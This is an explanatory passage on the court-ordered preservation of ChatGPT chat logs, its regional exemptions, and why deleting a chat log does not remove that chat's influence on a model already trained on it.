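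Under the October agreement, OpenAI no longer had to keep saved chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, attribute this exclusion to privacy compliance. If a user in Paris and another in Chicago both deleted a chat in July 2025, OpenAI could erase the Paris chat after the agreement but had to keep the Chicago one. OpenAI would also have to keep the Paris chat if its account was linked to one of the listed domains.

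Maatman and his co-authors, who advise companies, recommend building systems that can pause deletion for one region, product or group of users. This would also help users, because a judge can't easily issue a narrower preservation order if a company can only keep everything or delete everything.

### Retention, training and what deletion can undo

OpenAI promises to permanently remove deleted ChatGPT chats and API content within 30 days. Because removal can take that long, the preservation order probably covered some chats that users had deleted as early as mid-April 2025. A court order can override any promise to delete, so a service that never stores conversations better protects someone with a very sensitive question.

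Keeping a chat and training on it are separate acts. A company can be obliged to keep a chat that it has no permission to use for training. OpenAI, for example, stated that only a small legal and security team could access the chats it saved for the court, and that they could be used only to meet legal obligations. A company could also train on a chat and then delete the log.

If a model has already trained on a chat, deleting the log does not undo the changes that training made to the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions. The surest way to remove the chat's influence is to return to a version of the model from before it trained on the chat and repeat the later training without it. If a 1,000-token chat was part of a pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens, repeating the whole run would take about 15 billion times as much computing as training on the chat did. If the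 developer used the chat only for fine-tuning, it can keep the pretrained model and repeat just the fine-tuning.

One chat among billions usually has little effect on a model, so few developers would retrain for a single deletion request. For personal information, respecting an opt-out before training is much better than deleting the log afterwards. A developer that might have to retrain also needs to know which chats went into which model. It can keep a list of ID numbers without keeping the conversations, though a number still linked to a person's account may itself be personal data.
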